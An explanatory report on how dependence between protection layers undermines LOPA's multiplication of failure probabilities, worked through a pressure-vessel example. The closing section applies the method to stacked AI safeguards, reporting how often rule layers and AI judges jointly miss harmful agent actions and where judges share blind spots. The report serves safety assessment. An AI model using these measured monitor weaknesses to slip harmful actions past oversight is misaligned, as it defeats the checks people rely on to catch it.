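A Bayesian network for the original case has arrows from the transmitter to the alarm and the trip, and from fouling to the trip and the relief valve. The alarm fails with probability 1 if the transmitter has failed and 0.098 otherwise. The trip fails with probability 1 if the transmitter has failed or there is fouling, and 0.007 otherwise. The relief valve fails with probability 1 if there is fouling and 0.009 otherwise. Summing over the four combinations of transmitter and fouling states gives 0.000124, the same as the fault tree.

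| Method | All three layers fail | Vessel bursts, per year | Against the tolerable 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOPA product, full credit | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | Passes with a factor of 10 to spare |
| LOPA, no credit for the trip | 0.001 | 0.0001 | Misses by a factor of 10 |
| Single β of 1% | 0.00011 | 0.000011 | Misses by 10% |
| Single β of 10% | 0.00101 | 0.0001 | Misses by a factor of 10 |
| Fault tree | 0.000124 | 0.0000124 | Misses by 24% |
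| Bayesian network | 0.000124 | 0.0000124 | Misses by 24% |

The network's result changes when plant staff get new information. Suppose a test finds that the trip doesn't act, and nobody yet knows why. There is then a 20% chance that the transmitter has failed and a 10% chance of fouling. The alarm's PFD rises from 0.1 to 0.28, and the relief valve's from 0.01 to 0.11. The probability that both the alarm and the relief valve would fail is 0.0124, whereas multiplying their original PFDs gives 0.001.

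The technician's next finding matters even more. The table gives the burst frequency while the plant runs with the fault unrepaired.

| Known about the failed trip | Alarm fails | Relief valve fails | Both fail | Vessel bursts, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause unknown | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.0124 | 0.0012 |
| One of its remaining parts, with no shared fault | 0.098 | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 0.00009 |
| Transmitter | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
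| Fouling | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A failed trip is thus about 100 times more dangerous when fouling is the cause than when the fault lies in the trip alone. A failed transmitter would explain the trip's failure, so finding one makes fouling unlikely again and lowers the relief valve's PFD from 0.11 back to 0.01.

If the test finds a failed relief valve instead, the trip's PFD rises to 0.11 but the alarm's stays at 0.1. A crew with time for only one more check should therefore test the trip. In a lecture, Zio (2025) lists testing redundant components after an observed failure as a defence against dependent failures.

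A fault tree can give the same answers, since dividing the joint failure probability by the trip's PFD also gives 0.0124. A network is more convenient when findings arrive one after another, if somebody records them. Bridges and colleagues count every layer found in a failed state as a near miss. They think companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for each accident, but estimate that companies actually report about two.

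### Where to spend money

Fouling combined with a failure in the alarm's remaining parts makes up 79% of the joint failure probability. The table compares ways of improving the vessel. The last column is the frequency that a LOPA worksheet would give after each change.

| Change | All three layers fail | Vessel bursts, per year | LOPA worksheet, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000124 | 0.0000124 | 0.000001 |
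| Separate transmitter for the trip | 0.000108 | 0.0000108 | 0.000001 |
| Relief valve's remaining failures cut tenfold | 0.000102 | 0.0000102 | 0.0000002 |
| Alarm's remaining failures halved | 0.000072 | 0.0000072 | 0.0000005 |
| Fouling halved | 0.000074 | 0.0000074 | 0.0000009 |
| Fouling eliminated | 0.000024 | 0.0000024 | 0.0000008 |

An engineer who looked only for shared instruments would probably buy the second transmitter, and the vessel would still miss its target. Someone working from the LOPA worksheet would choose the better relief valve, which seems to reduce the risk by 80% but reduces it by less than 20%.

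Eliminating the fouling would reduce the risk fivefold but hardly change the worksheet result. Complete elimination may be unrealistic, but halving the fouling would be enough to meet the target, and more frequent cleaning might achieve that without a new safety device.

Halving the alarm's remaining failures works about as well, and most of those failures are probably the operator's. But the company would have to show that the operator had improved. Bridges and colleagues say that a human response needs validation before it counts as a layer, and that most companies have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. The 0.1 in the largest cut set is therefore often an assumption.

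The fouling probability is uncertain too. Bridges and colleagues warn against taking values from handbooks, because a relief valve in clean gas has a very different reliability from one in acid. With yearly inspections, a fouling probability of 0.001 corresponds to about one fouling in 500 years, so no single plant could measure it. If the true value were 0.0003, the vessel would burst 0.0000054 times a year and meet its target. At 0.003, it would burst 0.000032 times a year, about three times the target. The vessel meets its target only if the fouling probability is below about 0.00076. The 24% miss is well within this uncertainty, but even at 0.0003 the burst rate would be below the target by less than a factor of two.

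### Choosing a method

Every method needs the frequency of the initiating event. Beyond that, the inputs for this vessel differ less than the methods' reputations suggest.

| Method | Inputs for the three layers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LOPA product | Three PFDs | All shared causes |
| Single β | Three PFDs and β | Which layers each cause disables |
| Fault tree | Five probabilities and the connections | Causes nobody has identified, and conditions that only make a failure more likely |
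| Bayesian network | The same five here, and more if a condition has partial effects | Causes nobody has identified |

Most of the extra work in a fault tree is tracing the connections. After that, a tree this small takes minutes.

An analyst can check whether a fault tree is worthwhile by doing the LOPA twice, first with full credit for every layer and then with credit only for layers that share nothing. If dependence is positive, the true frequency lies between the two results, here 0.000001 and 0.0001 per year. A fault tree would be unnecessary if the company tolerated 0.0001 bursts a year, because the vessel would pass both times, or if it tolerated only 0.0000001, because the vessel would fail both times and need more protection in any case. The actual target, 0.00001, lies between the results, so a better calculation can change the decision. Without one, a company that follows the independence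 rule would look for another layer with a PFD of 0.1, when halving the fouling might be enough.

Tolo and Andrews describe the usual alternative, in which analysts and regulators make cautious assumptions to compensate for simplifications. The result can be too cautious or not cautious enough, by an unknown amount. Omitting the trip makes the estimate for this vessel about eight times too high, but a designer could not know that without doing the fuller calculation.

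For a few shared causes, an analyst can get close without drawing a tree. The method is to multiply each cause's probability by the PFDs of the layers it does not disable, and add the ordinary product:

0.002 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.00001 = 0.00013.

This is 5% above the fault tree's total because the shortcut counts some combinations twice, so the error is on the safe side. With more layers, those that survive one shared cause may share another, and the shortcut's total can then be too low.

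The beta factor is more useful as part of the fault tree than as a replacement for it. If 5% of the trip's remaining failures had a cause that also disabled the relief valve, the joint failure probability would rise from 0.000124 to about 0.000158. The 5% is a guess, but it shows how much an unlisted cause could raise the probability.

A network is worth the extra effort if a condition has partial effects or if staff will act on updated probabilities. For example, fouling might always disable the trip but plug the relief valve only half the time. If the relief valve's PFD stays at 0.01, the joint failure probability is about 0.000076, and the vessel passes. An analyst could represent this in a fault tree by adding an event for severe fouling, but that becomes awkward with many such conditions.

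Calculating with probability ranges can show which dependence is worth investigating. In *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) recalculated an established fault tree for a pressure tank, giving each component a range of failure probabilities.

| Assumption about dependence | Tank system fails |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.000030 to 0.000041 |
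| Mixed, with some correlations known | 0.000029 to 0.000066 |
| Unknown | 0.000025 to 0.000191 |

The failure probability would stay below a limit of 0.0001 under the first two assumptions but could exceed it under the third. The highest value, 0.000191, is the sum of the upper failure probabilities of the tank, one relay and the pressure switch. The tank and the relay can each cause the failure alone, so dependence cannot increase their contribution. The pressure switch contributes only if its backup also fails. An analyst checking the limit therefore needs to investigate only whether the switch and its backup fail together.

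In a second version, Miralles-Dolz and colleagues also included the uncertainty in the relays' failure data. The probability of meeting the 0.0001 limit was at least 0.97 assuming independence and at least 0.88 assuming mixed dependence. With unknown dependence, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

Few scenarios need these calculations. The originators of LOPA expected companies to use even LOPA on only 1% to 5% of the scenarios that a hazard study finds, mainly those that confuse the study team. Bridges and colleagues complain that some companies now apply it to every scenario, which takes time away from finding new hazards. They also cite industry guidance that accepts a qualitative first pass, followed by quantitative analysis of any trip that appears to need SIL 3 or 4. Such a trip has a PFD below 0.001, so even a rare shared cause can account for most of its failure probability.

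None of the four calculations allows for an initiating event that is also a common cause, such as the fires, floods and losses of outside power that Zio lists. Fouling could be one if the solids also jammed the control valve. If this caused 1% of control failures, the trip and the relief valve would already be disabled on those demands, leaving only the alarm. The vessel would then burst about 0.00011 times a year, nine times the fault tree's result and 11 times the target.

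## Whether rounded-up failure values cover the missing dependence

The vessel calculations treated the worksheet PFDs as exact, but LOPA analysts normally round a PFD up to a power of ten, so a relief valve that fails on 3 demands in 1,000 is entered as 0.01. People who defend simple multiplication argue that rounding makes the product too high to begin with, and that this overestimate offsets the effect of moderate dependence between layers. In line with that premise, AIChE refers to LOPA's "conservative rules and order of magnitude estimates", and *Simplified Uncertainty Analysis of LOPA Results* (2013) calls LOPA's failure probabilities conservative but representative.

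### How much dependence the rounding covers

Let p be the true PFD of each of two layers, and kp the value in the worksheet. The worksheet then gives a joint failure probability of k²p². With a beta factor of β, the true figure is about βp + p², so the product is high enough if

βp + p² ≤ k²p².

Dividing by p and rearranging gives

β ≤ (k² − 1)p.

| True PFD | Worksheet value | k | Largest β that the rounding covers |
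|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 30% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 0.003 | 0.01 | 3.3 | 3% |
| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.15% |
| 0.0003 | 0.001 | 3.3 | 0.3% |

The limit is proportional to p, so the same rounding covers a tenth as much dependence when the layers are ten times less likely to fail. The defence is quite good for two weak layers, such as a pair of operator responses, but poor for two devices with worksheet values of 0.01 and almost useless for two at 0.001.

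Rounding up to the next power of ten raises a PFD by at most a factor of 10. A worksheet value of 0.01 therefore covers a β of at most 9.9% if the true PFD is 0.001, and at most 0.2% if the true PFD is 0.009. Even 9.9% is below every value that the Norwegian maintenance study proposed for pairs of similar devices.

Rounding up reduces the error even when it doesn't remove it. Suppose the trip and the relief valve each have a true PFD of 0.003, which the worksheet rounds up to 0.01, and a β of 10%. Their joint failure probability is about 0.00031, three times the worksheet's 0.0001. If their true PFDs were 0.01, it would be 11 times the worksheet's figure. With true PFDs of 0.003, the vessel bursts 0.0000031 times a year, which meets its target but is still more often than the worksheet's 0.000001.

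The other figures in the worksheet may have slack too. If the control loop really fails 0.03 times a year instead of 0.1, and the operator misses 5% of alarms instead of 10%, the worksheet doesn't underestimate the burst frequency unless β between the trip and the relief valve exceeds about 22%. Most of the field values are below that. But offsetting the dependence between this one pair of layers would use up the slack in all four figures, leaving none for a transmitter shared by the alarm and the trip or for solids that also jam the control valve.

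Rounding up covers less dependence when there is a third layer and one cause can disable all three. The limit becomes (k³ − 1)p², which is only 0.03% for true PFDs of 0.003 with worksheet values of 0.01. The third layer adds another rounded-up value, but it shrinks the product much more than the shared term.

The analyst also needs to know k, which requires knowing the true PFD. Bridges and colleagues report that some plant staff believe their equipment is much better than the published values, even though the site has only perhaps 20 years of history. If one relief valve passes 20 yearly tests without a failure, its PFD could still be as high as 0.14, at 95% confidence. Showing that the PFD is below 0.003 would take about 1,000 tests without a failure.

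### A product of conservative claims

Littlewood and Povyakalo heard the same defence from engineers who were licensing a protection system with two software-based channels, either of which was enough on its own. The system's failure probability could be no higher than 0.000001. The engineers claimed 0.0001 for one channel and 0.01 for the other, and multiplied them to get the required figure. They accepted that the channels might not be independent, but thought both claims were so pessimistic that the product would still be conservative.

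Littlewood and Povyakalo object that rounding up each layer's failure probability uses pessimism about the layers to offset optimism about their independence, without measuring either. They therefore ask what an assessor has to believe for the pessimism to be enough.

Littlewood and Povyakalo's analysis needs one judgement from the assessor, the probability d that the channels fail together more often than the product of their true PFDs. They call this probability the doubt. Some engineers and regulators told them they would instead state a confidence in independence, such as 90% confidence that two channels fail independently. Littlewood and Povyakalo think this is the wrong statement, because exact independence is a single point on a scale from no shared failures to complete overlap. An assessor can more reasonably be 90% sure that the channels are no worse than independent.

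The assessor says nothing about how bad the dependence might be, so the calculation assumes the worst. With probability 1 − d the joint failure probability equals the product, and with probability d the better channel never fails alone. If p₁ is the smaller PFD,

expected joint failure probability ≤ (1 − d)p₁p₂ + dp₁.

For this to be no higher than a claimed value c, the doubt has to satisfy

d ≤ (c − p₁p₂)/(p₁ − p₁p₂).

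If the true PFDs are exactly 0.0001 and 0.01, the right-hand side is zero, and the engineers' claim of 0.000001 holds only for an assessor with no doubt. The claim can allow for some doubt only if the true PFDs are lower than claimed. The table gives the largest doubt compatible with the claim, before any testing and after the whole system has handled a number of test demands without failing. The tested figures in the last three rows are Littlewood and Povyakalo's, and the rest follow from their formula.

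| True PFDs of the channels | No tests | 10,000 demands | 50,000 demands | 100,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 and 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 and 0.001 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 21.1% |
| 0.00001 and 0.01 | 9.1% | 9.9% | 14.1% | 21.2% |
| 0.0001 and 0.0001 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 12.4% | 22.9% |

In both the second and third rows, the true product is ten times better than the claimed one, yet without tests one row allows ten times as much doubt as the other. The allowed doubt depends on which channel is better than claimed. A channel with a PFD of 0.00001 nearly meets the target by itself, so the system can tolerate a fair chance that the other channel adds nothing. Littlewood and Povyakalo point out that relying on this defeats the purpose of combining two channels of modest reliability. Improving only the other channel hardly helps. In the last row, that channel's true PFD is 100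 times better than claimed, but the doubt allowed without tests is still only 1%.

Testing helps more, because two layers whose failures overlapped completely would probably have failed together at least once in 50,000 demands. The worst remaining case is a weaker dependence that the tests could have missed.

It is harder to say how much doubt is reasonable. Littlewood and Povyakalo could estimate it from only one set of data, the 27 student programs of 1986. A statistical test rejected "no worse than independence" for 23 of 162 pairs, which suggests a doubt of 14%. That is slightly too large for any row of the table at 50,000 demands. It may also be an underestimate, because the test can miss dependence in a pair that rarely fails. They add that the students' task and working conditions were unlike those of a real protection system, and that they know of no published data from real ones.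 To collect such data, operators would have to record each occasion when one channel failed and the other worked.

The same formula applies to the vessel. If the trip and the relief valve have true PFDs of 0.003, the worksheet's 0.0001 is high enough only if the chance that they share all their failures is below 3%. The limit on β is also 3%, because a 3% chance that the layers share all their failures gives the same expected joint failure probability as certainty that they share 3% of them. The chemical company is also limited to the first column of the table, because a control loop that fails once in ten years will never produce 10,000 demands.

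Complete overlap is a harsh assumption for two such different devices. An assessor who could show that they fail together on at most one demand in 1,000 could have a doubt of up to 9%. Littlewood and Povyakalo see their method mainly as a way for a regulator to challenge a claim. The regulator uses the PFDs and the number of tests to calculate how small the applicant's doubt must be, and the applicant has to explain why it is that small. For the vessel, the applicant would have to trace what the two devices share, which is the work the rounding was supposed to make unnecessary.

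### Worksheet values that are too low

Both limits assume that the true PFD is lower than the worksheet value. For relief valves this is sometimes false. According to Bridges and colleagues, the company studies found block valves shut 1% to 4% of the time, despite tags certifying that they were sealed open. The same studies put the PFD of the relief valve itself at 0.001 to 0.02. Adding the two ranges gives a failure probability of about 0.011 to 0.06 for the whole layer, so a worksheet value of 0.01 is too low over the entire range.

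If a relief valve has a PFD of 0.005 and its block valve is shut 2% of the time, its effective PFD is about 0.025. Multiplying that by a trip's true PFD of 0.003 gives 0.000075, which is below the worksheet's 0.0001 only because the trip is better than its worksheet value. A shared cause that disabled both layers on one demand in 40,000 would raise the total to 0.0001, even though it would account for less than 1% of the trip's failures.

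The CCPS committee restores the slack by assigning a value of 0.1 to any relief valve with an ordinary block valve. The worksheet's product becomes 0.001, which doesn't understate the probability of both layers failing until almost a third of the trip's failures also disable the relief valve. A site can claim a lower value if independent audits show that crews leave the block valve shut less than 0.5% of the time, or if it installs something more reliable than a tag, such as a pair of relief valves behind a three-way valve that always leaves a path open to one of them.

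The older textbook values were not all upper limits. A table in *Identifying Independent Protection Layers*, a chapter of the 2001 textbook, lists the value used in the book and the range found in literature and industry. For an ordinary control system acting as a protection layer, the range is 0.01 to 0.1 and the book uses 0.1, the cautious end. For relief valves and rupture discs, the range extends up to 0.1 but the book uses 0.01, assuming adequate design, inspection and maintenance. The first value therefore includes a safety margin, but at a badly maintained plant the second gives a PFD that is ten times too low.

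### The argument that LOPA already overstates risk

In *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (2020), Beedle, a process safety consultant at ABB, worries about the opposite error, overestimating risk. Beedle thinks that LOPA's rules and cautious inputs often produce a false gap between calculated and tolerable risk, which companies then spend money to close.

The example is a vessel that can overfill with liquid until the pressure bursts it, killing someone on site. The company tolerates this 0.000001 times a year. The overfilling starts when either the level control fails (0.1 times a year) or an operator makes a mistake during one of two yearly start-ups (0.2 times a year). The vessel has a relief valve and a second control loop that vents excess pressure. Under an ordinary LOPA, the vessel also needs a trip with a PFD of 0.0083. Beedle keeps that trip and changes the other assumptions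 one at a time.

| Assumptions, each row adding to the one above | Fatal accidents per year |
|---|---|
| Complete independence required, someone always nearby | 0.00001 |
| Credit for the pressure loop, and for times when nobody is nearby | 0.00000025 |
| Level control fails suddenly only 0.01 times a year | 0.00000017 |
| Operator makes a mistake in 1% of start-ups, not 10% | 0.000000025 |
| Staff notice a failed pressure loop during routine use | 0.0000000025 |

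The first and last rows differ by a factor of 4,000. Beedle accepts the original LOPA as a suitable assessment and does not want to change the method, but concludes that the margin is large enough to question the cost of the trip.

Some of this conservatism is well supported. If each control loop failed dangerously 0.1 times a year, a site with 200 loops would have a dangerous failure every two or three weeks, and most of the LOPA teams that Beedle informally questioned had seen fewer. Analysts also tend to assume that a vessel bursts as soon as its protection fails. The pressure in Beedle's example cannot exceed 1.6 times the design pressure, whereas vessels built to the usual codes should withstand at least 2.3 times. Bridges and colleagues make the same complaint, but also give a case where analysts would have erred the other way. Before 2005, few would have predicted that a petrol tank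 overflowing at Buncefield in England could cause anything worse than a pool of burning fuel, but when one did overflow that year, it caused a series of explosions and a fire that engulfed 20 large tanks.

However, little of Beedle's factor of 4,000 comes from rounding up the layers' PFDs, and a factor of ten comes from relaxing the independence rule. The level control and the pressure loop run on the same control computer, so the strict rule gives the pressure loop no credit when the level control has failed. Beedle argues that a failure of the whole computer would probably shut down most of the plant, including the feed to the vessel. A fault that disables only these two loops is very unlikely if they use separate input and output cards.

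This argument is better than an appeal to rounding because it is based on a specific shared component and the effect of its failure. It also requires very little independence between the level control and pressure loops when the pressure loop has a PFD of 0.1. If 1% of level control failures also disabled the pressure loop, the pressure loop's failure probability on those demands would rise only to 0.109. In the last row of the table, where the pressure loop has a PFD of 0.01, the same 1% would nearly double its failure probability.

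The last row has another weakness. Its inputs are the most realistic, but they give the smallest product, which a shared cause can most easily exceed. Multiplying the PFDs of the pressure loop, the relief valve and the trip gives a joint failure probability of less than one in a million. Suppose all three vent into the same pipe, and the pipe is blocked on one demand in 10,000. The frequency of fatal accidents then rises 120-fold, to about 0.0000003 per year. That is still below the target, so Beedle's conclusion holds for this vessel, but the margin falls from a factor of 4,000 to 33.

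Beedle warns that the margin depends on the process and that nobody should take it for granted. If a company chooses a less reliable trip because the LOPA is conservative, that conservatism is no longer available to cover shared causes.

Beedle's preferred solution is to fit the feed pump with a different impeller. This would keep the pressure too low to burst the vessel, so it would no longer matter how often the layers fail together.

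### Failure data from one source

Rounding has to cover uncertainty as well as dependence. As in the earlier example of two trips of the same model, uncertainty about a PFD, p, that applies to both layers raises the expected product, because the average of p² exceeds the square of the average of p by the variance of p. Suppose the data for a valve model give an average PFD of 0.01, but the true value in the fluid being handled is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018. The expected probability that two such valves both fail is then 0.000164, compared with 0.0001 from squaring the average.

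Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, has published guidance on when to include it. But Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that the usual correction gives an overly conservative answer, and that treating the data as uncorrelated is more realistic and still errs on the safe side.

Whether to use the product of the averages or the average of the squares depends on what the spread in the data represents. If individual valves of the same model differ at random, the product of the averages is correct, because one valve may be bad and the other good. The average of the squares is correct if one unknown value applies to both valves.

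For LOPA the second case seems closer to the truth. *Estimates of accident frequency per scenario and per site*, from Process Improvement Institute, the consultancy where Bridges and Dowell work, explains that a quoted PFD of 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, and that nearly all of this variation comes from how well a site controls human error in maintenance, engineering and the warehouse. Those controls depend on management decisions about time and competence. A poorly managed site would therefore have PFDs at the high end of the range for both the trip and the relief valve, even though they are different devices with separate failure data.

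Process Improvement Institute nevertheless believes that all the values are conservative, and says it has seen real plants achieve the calculated frequencies. That belief is hard to reconcile with a range that extends as far above the quoted value as below it.

For two layers, uncertainty in the true PFD moderately reduces the amount of dependence that rounding covers. If the true PFD follows a lognormal distribution and lies within a factor of ten of its median with 95% probability, the average of its square is about four times the square of its average. For an average PFD of 0.003 and a worksheet value of 0.01, this lowers the largest β that the rounding covers from 3% to about 2%.

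The effect grows with more factors. Bridges and colleagues note that errors in the factors cancel only if the factors are independent, but they expect the errors to drift in the same direction. Suppose each of the four figures in the vessel's worksheet is equally likely to be three times too low or three times too high. If the four errors are independent, the expected burst frequency is about 8 times the worksheet's 0.000001 per year. If good or bad management moves all four figures together, the expected frequency is about 40 times the worksheet's value, or 0.00004 per year, and the vessel misses its target by a factor of four.

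Bridges and colleagues conclude that companies should not believe LOPA's numbers but can believe its comparisons between ways of reducing risk. That advice is sound for errors that affect every option equally, such as a control loop frequency that is too high throughout, but shared causes affect some options more than others. For the vessel with fouling, the worksheet ranked a better relief valve well above eliminating the fouling, although eliminating the fouling would reduce risk more.

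## Joint miss rates measured in stacked AI safeguards

Developers of AI systems stack safeguards much as engineers stack protection layers. A stack might start with fixed rules that block text matching known patterns, followed by a classifier, which is a model trained to recognise harmful requests. A language model called an AI judge may then decide whether a request or action is harmful, and a human reviewer may handle doubtful cases. In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) proposes seven such layers for government chatbots and describes an attack's chance of passing them all as the product of the layers' failure probabilities.

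For AI safeguards, a harmful case corresponds to a demand, and a safeguard's miss rate, the fraction of harmful cases it lets through, corresponds to its PFD. The understatement factor is calculated as before. AI safeguards are much less reliable than a trip or a relief valve, and many of those described below miss 10% or more of harmful cases. But researchers can run all of them on the same cases, so they can measure the joint miss rate instead of inferring it from a beta factor.

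### A rule layer and four AI judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint miss rates in safeguards for AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and change files. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, including 560 that a safeguard should block. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards.

The rule layer consisted of 174 text patterns. Three of the four judges were Anthropic models and the fourth came from OpenAI. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because it often named the threat.

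The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates gives 1.4%, close to the 1.3% (7 actions) that got past both. A second judge also missed 10.5%. Multiplying the two judges' rates gives 1.1%, but 5.2% (29 actions) got past both judges, so multiplying understates their joint miss rate by a factor of 4.7.

The correlation between the two judges' misses is about 0.43. The beta factor is about 46%, more than twice the highest value SINTEF proposed for pairs of similar devices on Norwegian installations.

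The rule layer's close match with the product is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. In two of Yang's three collections of cases, the rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions, partly because its developers had tuned or patched the rules using those cases. In the third, which includes many cloud-computing actions that the rules were not written for, it missed 46 of 87. The published correlations imply that the judge missed only one of those 87.

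In the other two collections, which contain 473 harmful actions, the rule layer missed 29 and the judge missed 58. If these misses were independent, both safeguards would have missed about 3.6 of the same actions. They both missed 6, so multiplying their miss rates understates joint misses by a factor of 1.7. Pooling all three collections hides this because the rule layer did worst where the judge did best. A company whose agents rarely use cloud services could not count on that offset.

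Six joint misses are too few to establish a factor of 1.7. The 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate of the rule layer and this judge runs from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang found no statistically significant dependence between the rule layer and any judge, but no pair passed a test that could have shown the dependence to be negligible. Yang concludes that the lack of detected dependence does not establish independence.

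Results were less favourable on another team's set of risky command-line snippets. Every safeguard missed most of them, and the joint miss rate for the rule layer and a judge was only about halfway between the rates expected under complete overlap and under independence.

### How many independent layers a stack is worth

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

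n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. This is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the measured joint miss rate. For the two judges it is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer. The rule layer and the judge are worth 2.06 layers. A value above 2 means that they missed slightly fewer cases together than the product predicts.

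Safeguards that overlap completely do not always score 1. The joint miss rate can be as high as the smallest separate miss rate, so the lowest possible score is

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g).

The floor is 1 when the two miss rates are equal and rises as they move apart. One crude blocklist in the study missed 86% of harmful actions. Its pairings with a judge had floors of 1.83 to 1.88, so their scores of 1.91 to 1.97 are only weak evidence that the layers were nearly independent.

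The size of the error depends on the miss rate as well as the score. For two safeguards with the same miss rate p and a score of n, multiplying their miss rates understates the joint miss rate by a factor of (1/p)^(2 − n). With a score of 1.32, that factor is 4.7 at a miss rate of 10.5%, but it would be 23 at 1%.

### When a safeguard refers a case to a person

Yang's safeguards could also return "review", which refers the action to a human. Yang did every calculation twice, counting referrals first as catches and then as misses. Referrals count as catches in the figures so far.

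Counting referrals as misses instead of catches matters most for the OpenAI judge, raising its miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8%. That judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other safeguards referred between 2 and 17. Adding it to the three Anthropic judges appeared to stop 21 more harmful actions, but 8 of these were only referred. The choice of how to count referrals reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time, counting them as catches favoured the judge that referred most.

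In LOPA terms, a referral is a demand on the reviewer, who is another layer. Counting a referral as a catch assumes a perfect reviewer, and counting it as a miss assumes there is no reviewer. Yang had no data on reviewers, but if a reviewer wrongly approved one referred action in ten, the OpenAI judge and the reviewer together would miss about 2.3%. If several safeguards refer cases to the same person, an analyst applying LOPA's rule for operating shifts would count that person only once.

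The next table treats referrals as misses, which suits a system without a reviewer.

| Safeguards | Product of miss rates | Measured joint miss rate | Understatement factor | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.5% | 1.3% (7 actions) | 0.8 | 2.09 |
| Two Anthropic judges | 1.5% | 6.3% (35) | 4.2 | 1.32 |
| Three Anthropic judges | 0.28% | 5.7% (32) | 20 | 1.46 |
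| All four judges | 0.028% | 3.4% (19) | 120 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 0.0039% | 0.36% (2) | 90 | 2.77 |

The third Anthropic judge stopped only 3 of the 35 actions that the other two had missed. The rule layer stopped 17 of the 19 that got past all four judges. The factor of 90 is very uncertain because only two actions are left in the last row, but its 95% interval still runs from about 11 to 330.

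Lowering one layer's miss rate does not necessarily improve the stack. Yang added a set of cloud-security rules that reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Multiplying the layers' miss rates would therefore give a joint miss rate one-fifth lower for any stack containing the rule layer. But the new rules stopped no additional action that had got past three judges, because the judges already caught nearly everything the new rules caught. On the cloud collection, the rule layer's misses also became more correlated with those of every judge.

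Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three collections. It and the OpenAI judge together were equivalent to 1.26 layers, no better than two Anthropic judges.

The individual miss rates were less stable than the pattern of dependence. One Anthropic judge missed 95 harmful actions, while an earlier version of the same model missed 21. For another judge, a version Yang had not requested answered 50 of the 112 batches of cases, and in 36 of these only the call log revealed the substitution. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, two judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rule layer plus a judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18, again counting referrals as misses. A developer who measures miss rates once and multiplies them could therefore be using inaccurate rates as well as wrongly treating the layers as independent.

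### Difficult cases or shared blind spots

Two judges may miss the same action because it is hard for any safeguard to recognise, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or because their training left them with the same blind spot.

Yang tried to measure how much of the excess in joint misses was due to difficulty. For each pair of judges, Yang defined an action's difficulty as the fraction of the other safeguards that missed it. Yang then grouped the actions by difficulty, calculated how many joint misses to expect if the two judges were independent within each group, and compared the total with the actual number.

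| Safeguards used to score difficulty | Share of the excess, referrals as catches | Share of the excess, referrals as misses |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 54% | 62% |
| The other two judges and the rule layer | 32% | 48% |

The share depends on which layers are used to score difficulty. The rule layer's misses say little about which actions are hard for a judge, so including that layer makes the score less precise and lowers the share. Yang therefore considers the share impossible to determine from these data.

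Leaving out the rule layer does not solve the problem. If all four judges share a blind spot, the other two will also miss the action, and the calculation will attribute the miss to a difficult case rather than to the models' shared weakness. Telling these causes apart would require a measure of difficulty that does not come from similar models.

Yang also found that disguised commands, such as encoded text, fooled both judges at once less often than other harmful actions did, although the test for encoded and indirect commands rested on at most three joint misses.

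### Errors that language models have in common

Studies of other tasks have found similar overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random.

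These percentages are not joint miss rates, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, which would raise agreement even between unrelated models. Safeguards that can only allow or block have one way to miss a harmful case, so the measure needed is how often they miss the same case.

Studies of judging panels come closer to that. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

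effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. The nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and at that correlation no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6.

All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. Multiplying their error rates, which ranged from 28% to 36%, gives an expected 0.04 such questions, which understates the actual number by a factor of about 1,300. People may also have disagreed on some of those 51 questions, in which case it is debatable whether the minority answer is an error.

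*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less overlap among ten openly available models, which were worth 3.5 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth 2.6. The next table applies the two-layer correlation formula to each study's average correlation. For *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, that correlation is inferred from the 3.5 votes.

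| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes | Understatement factor for two safeguards that each miss 10% | For two that each miss 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 21 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 37 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 40 |

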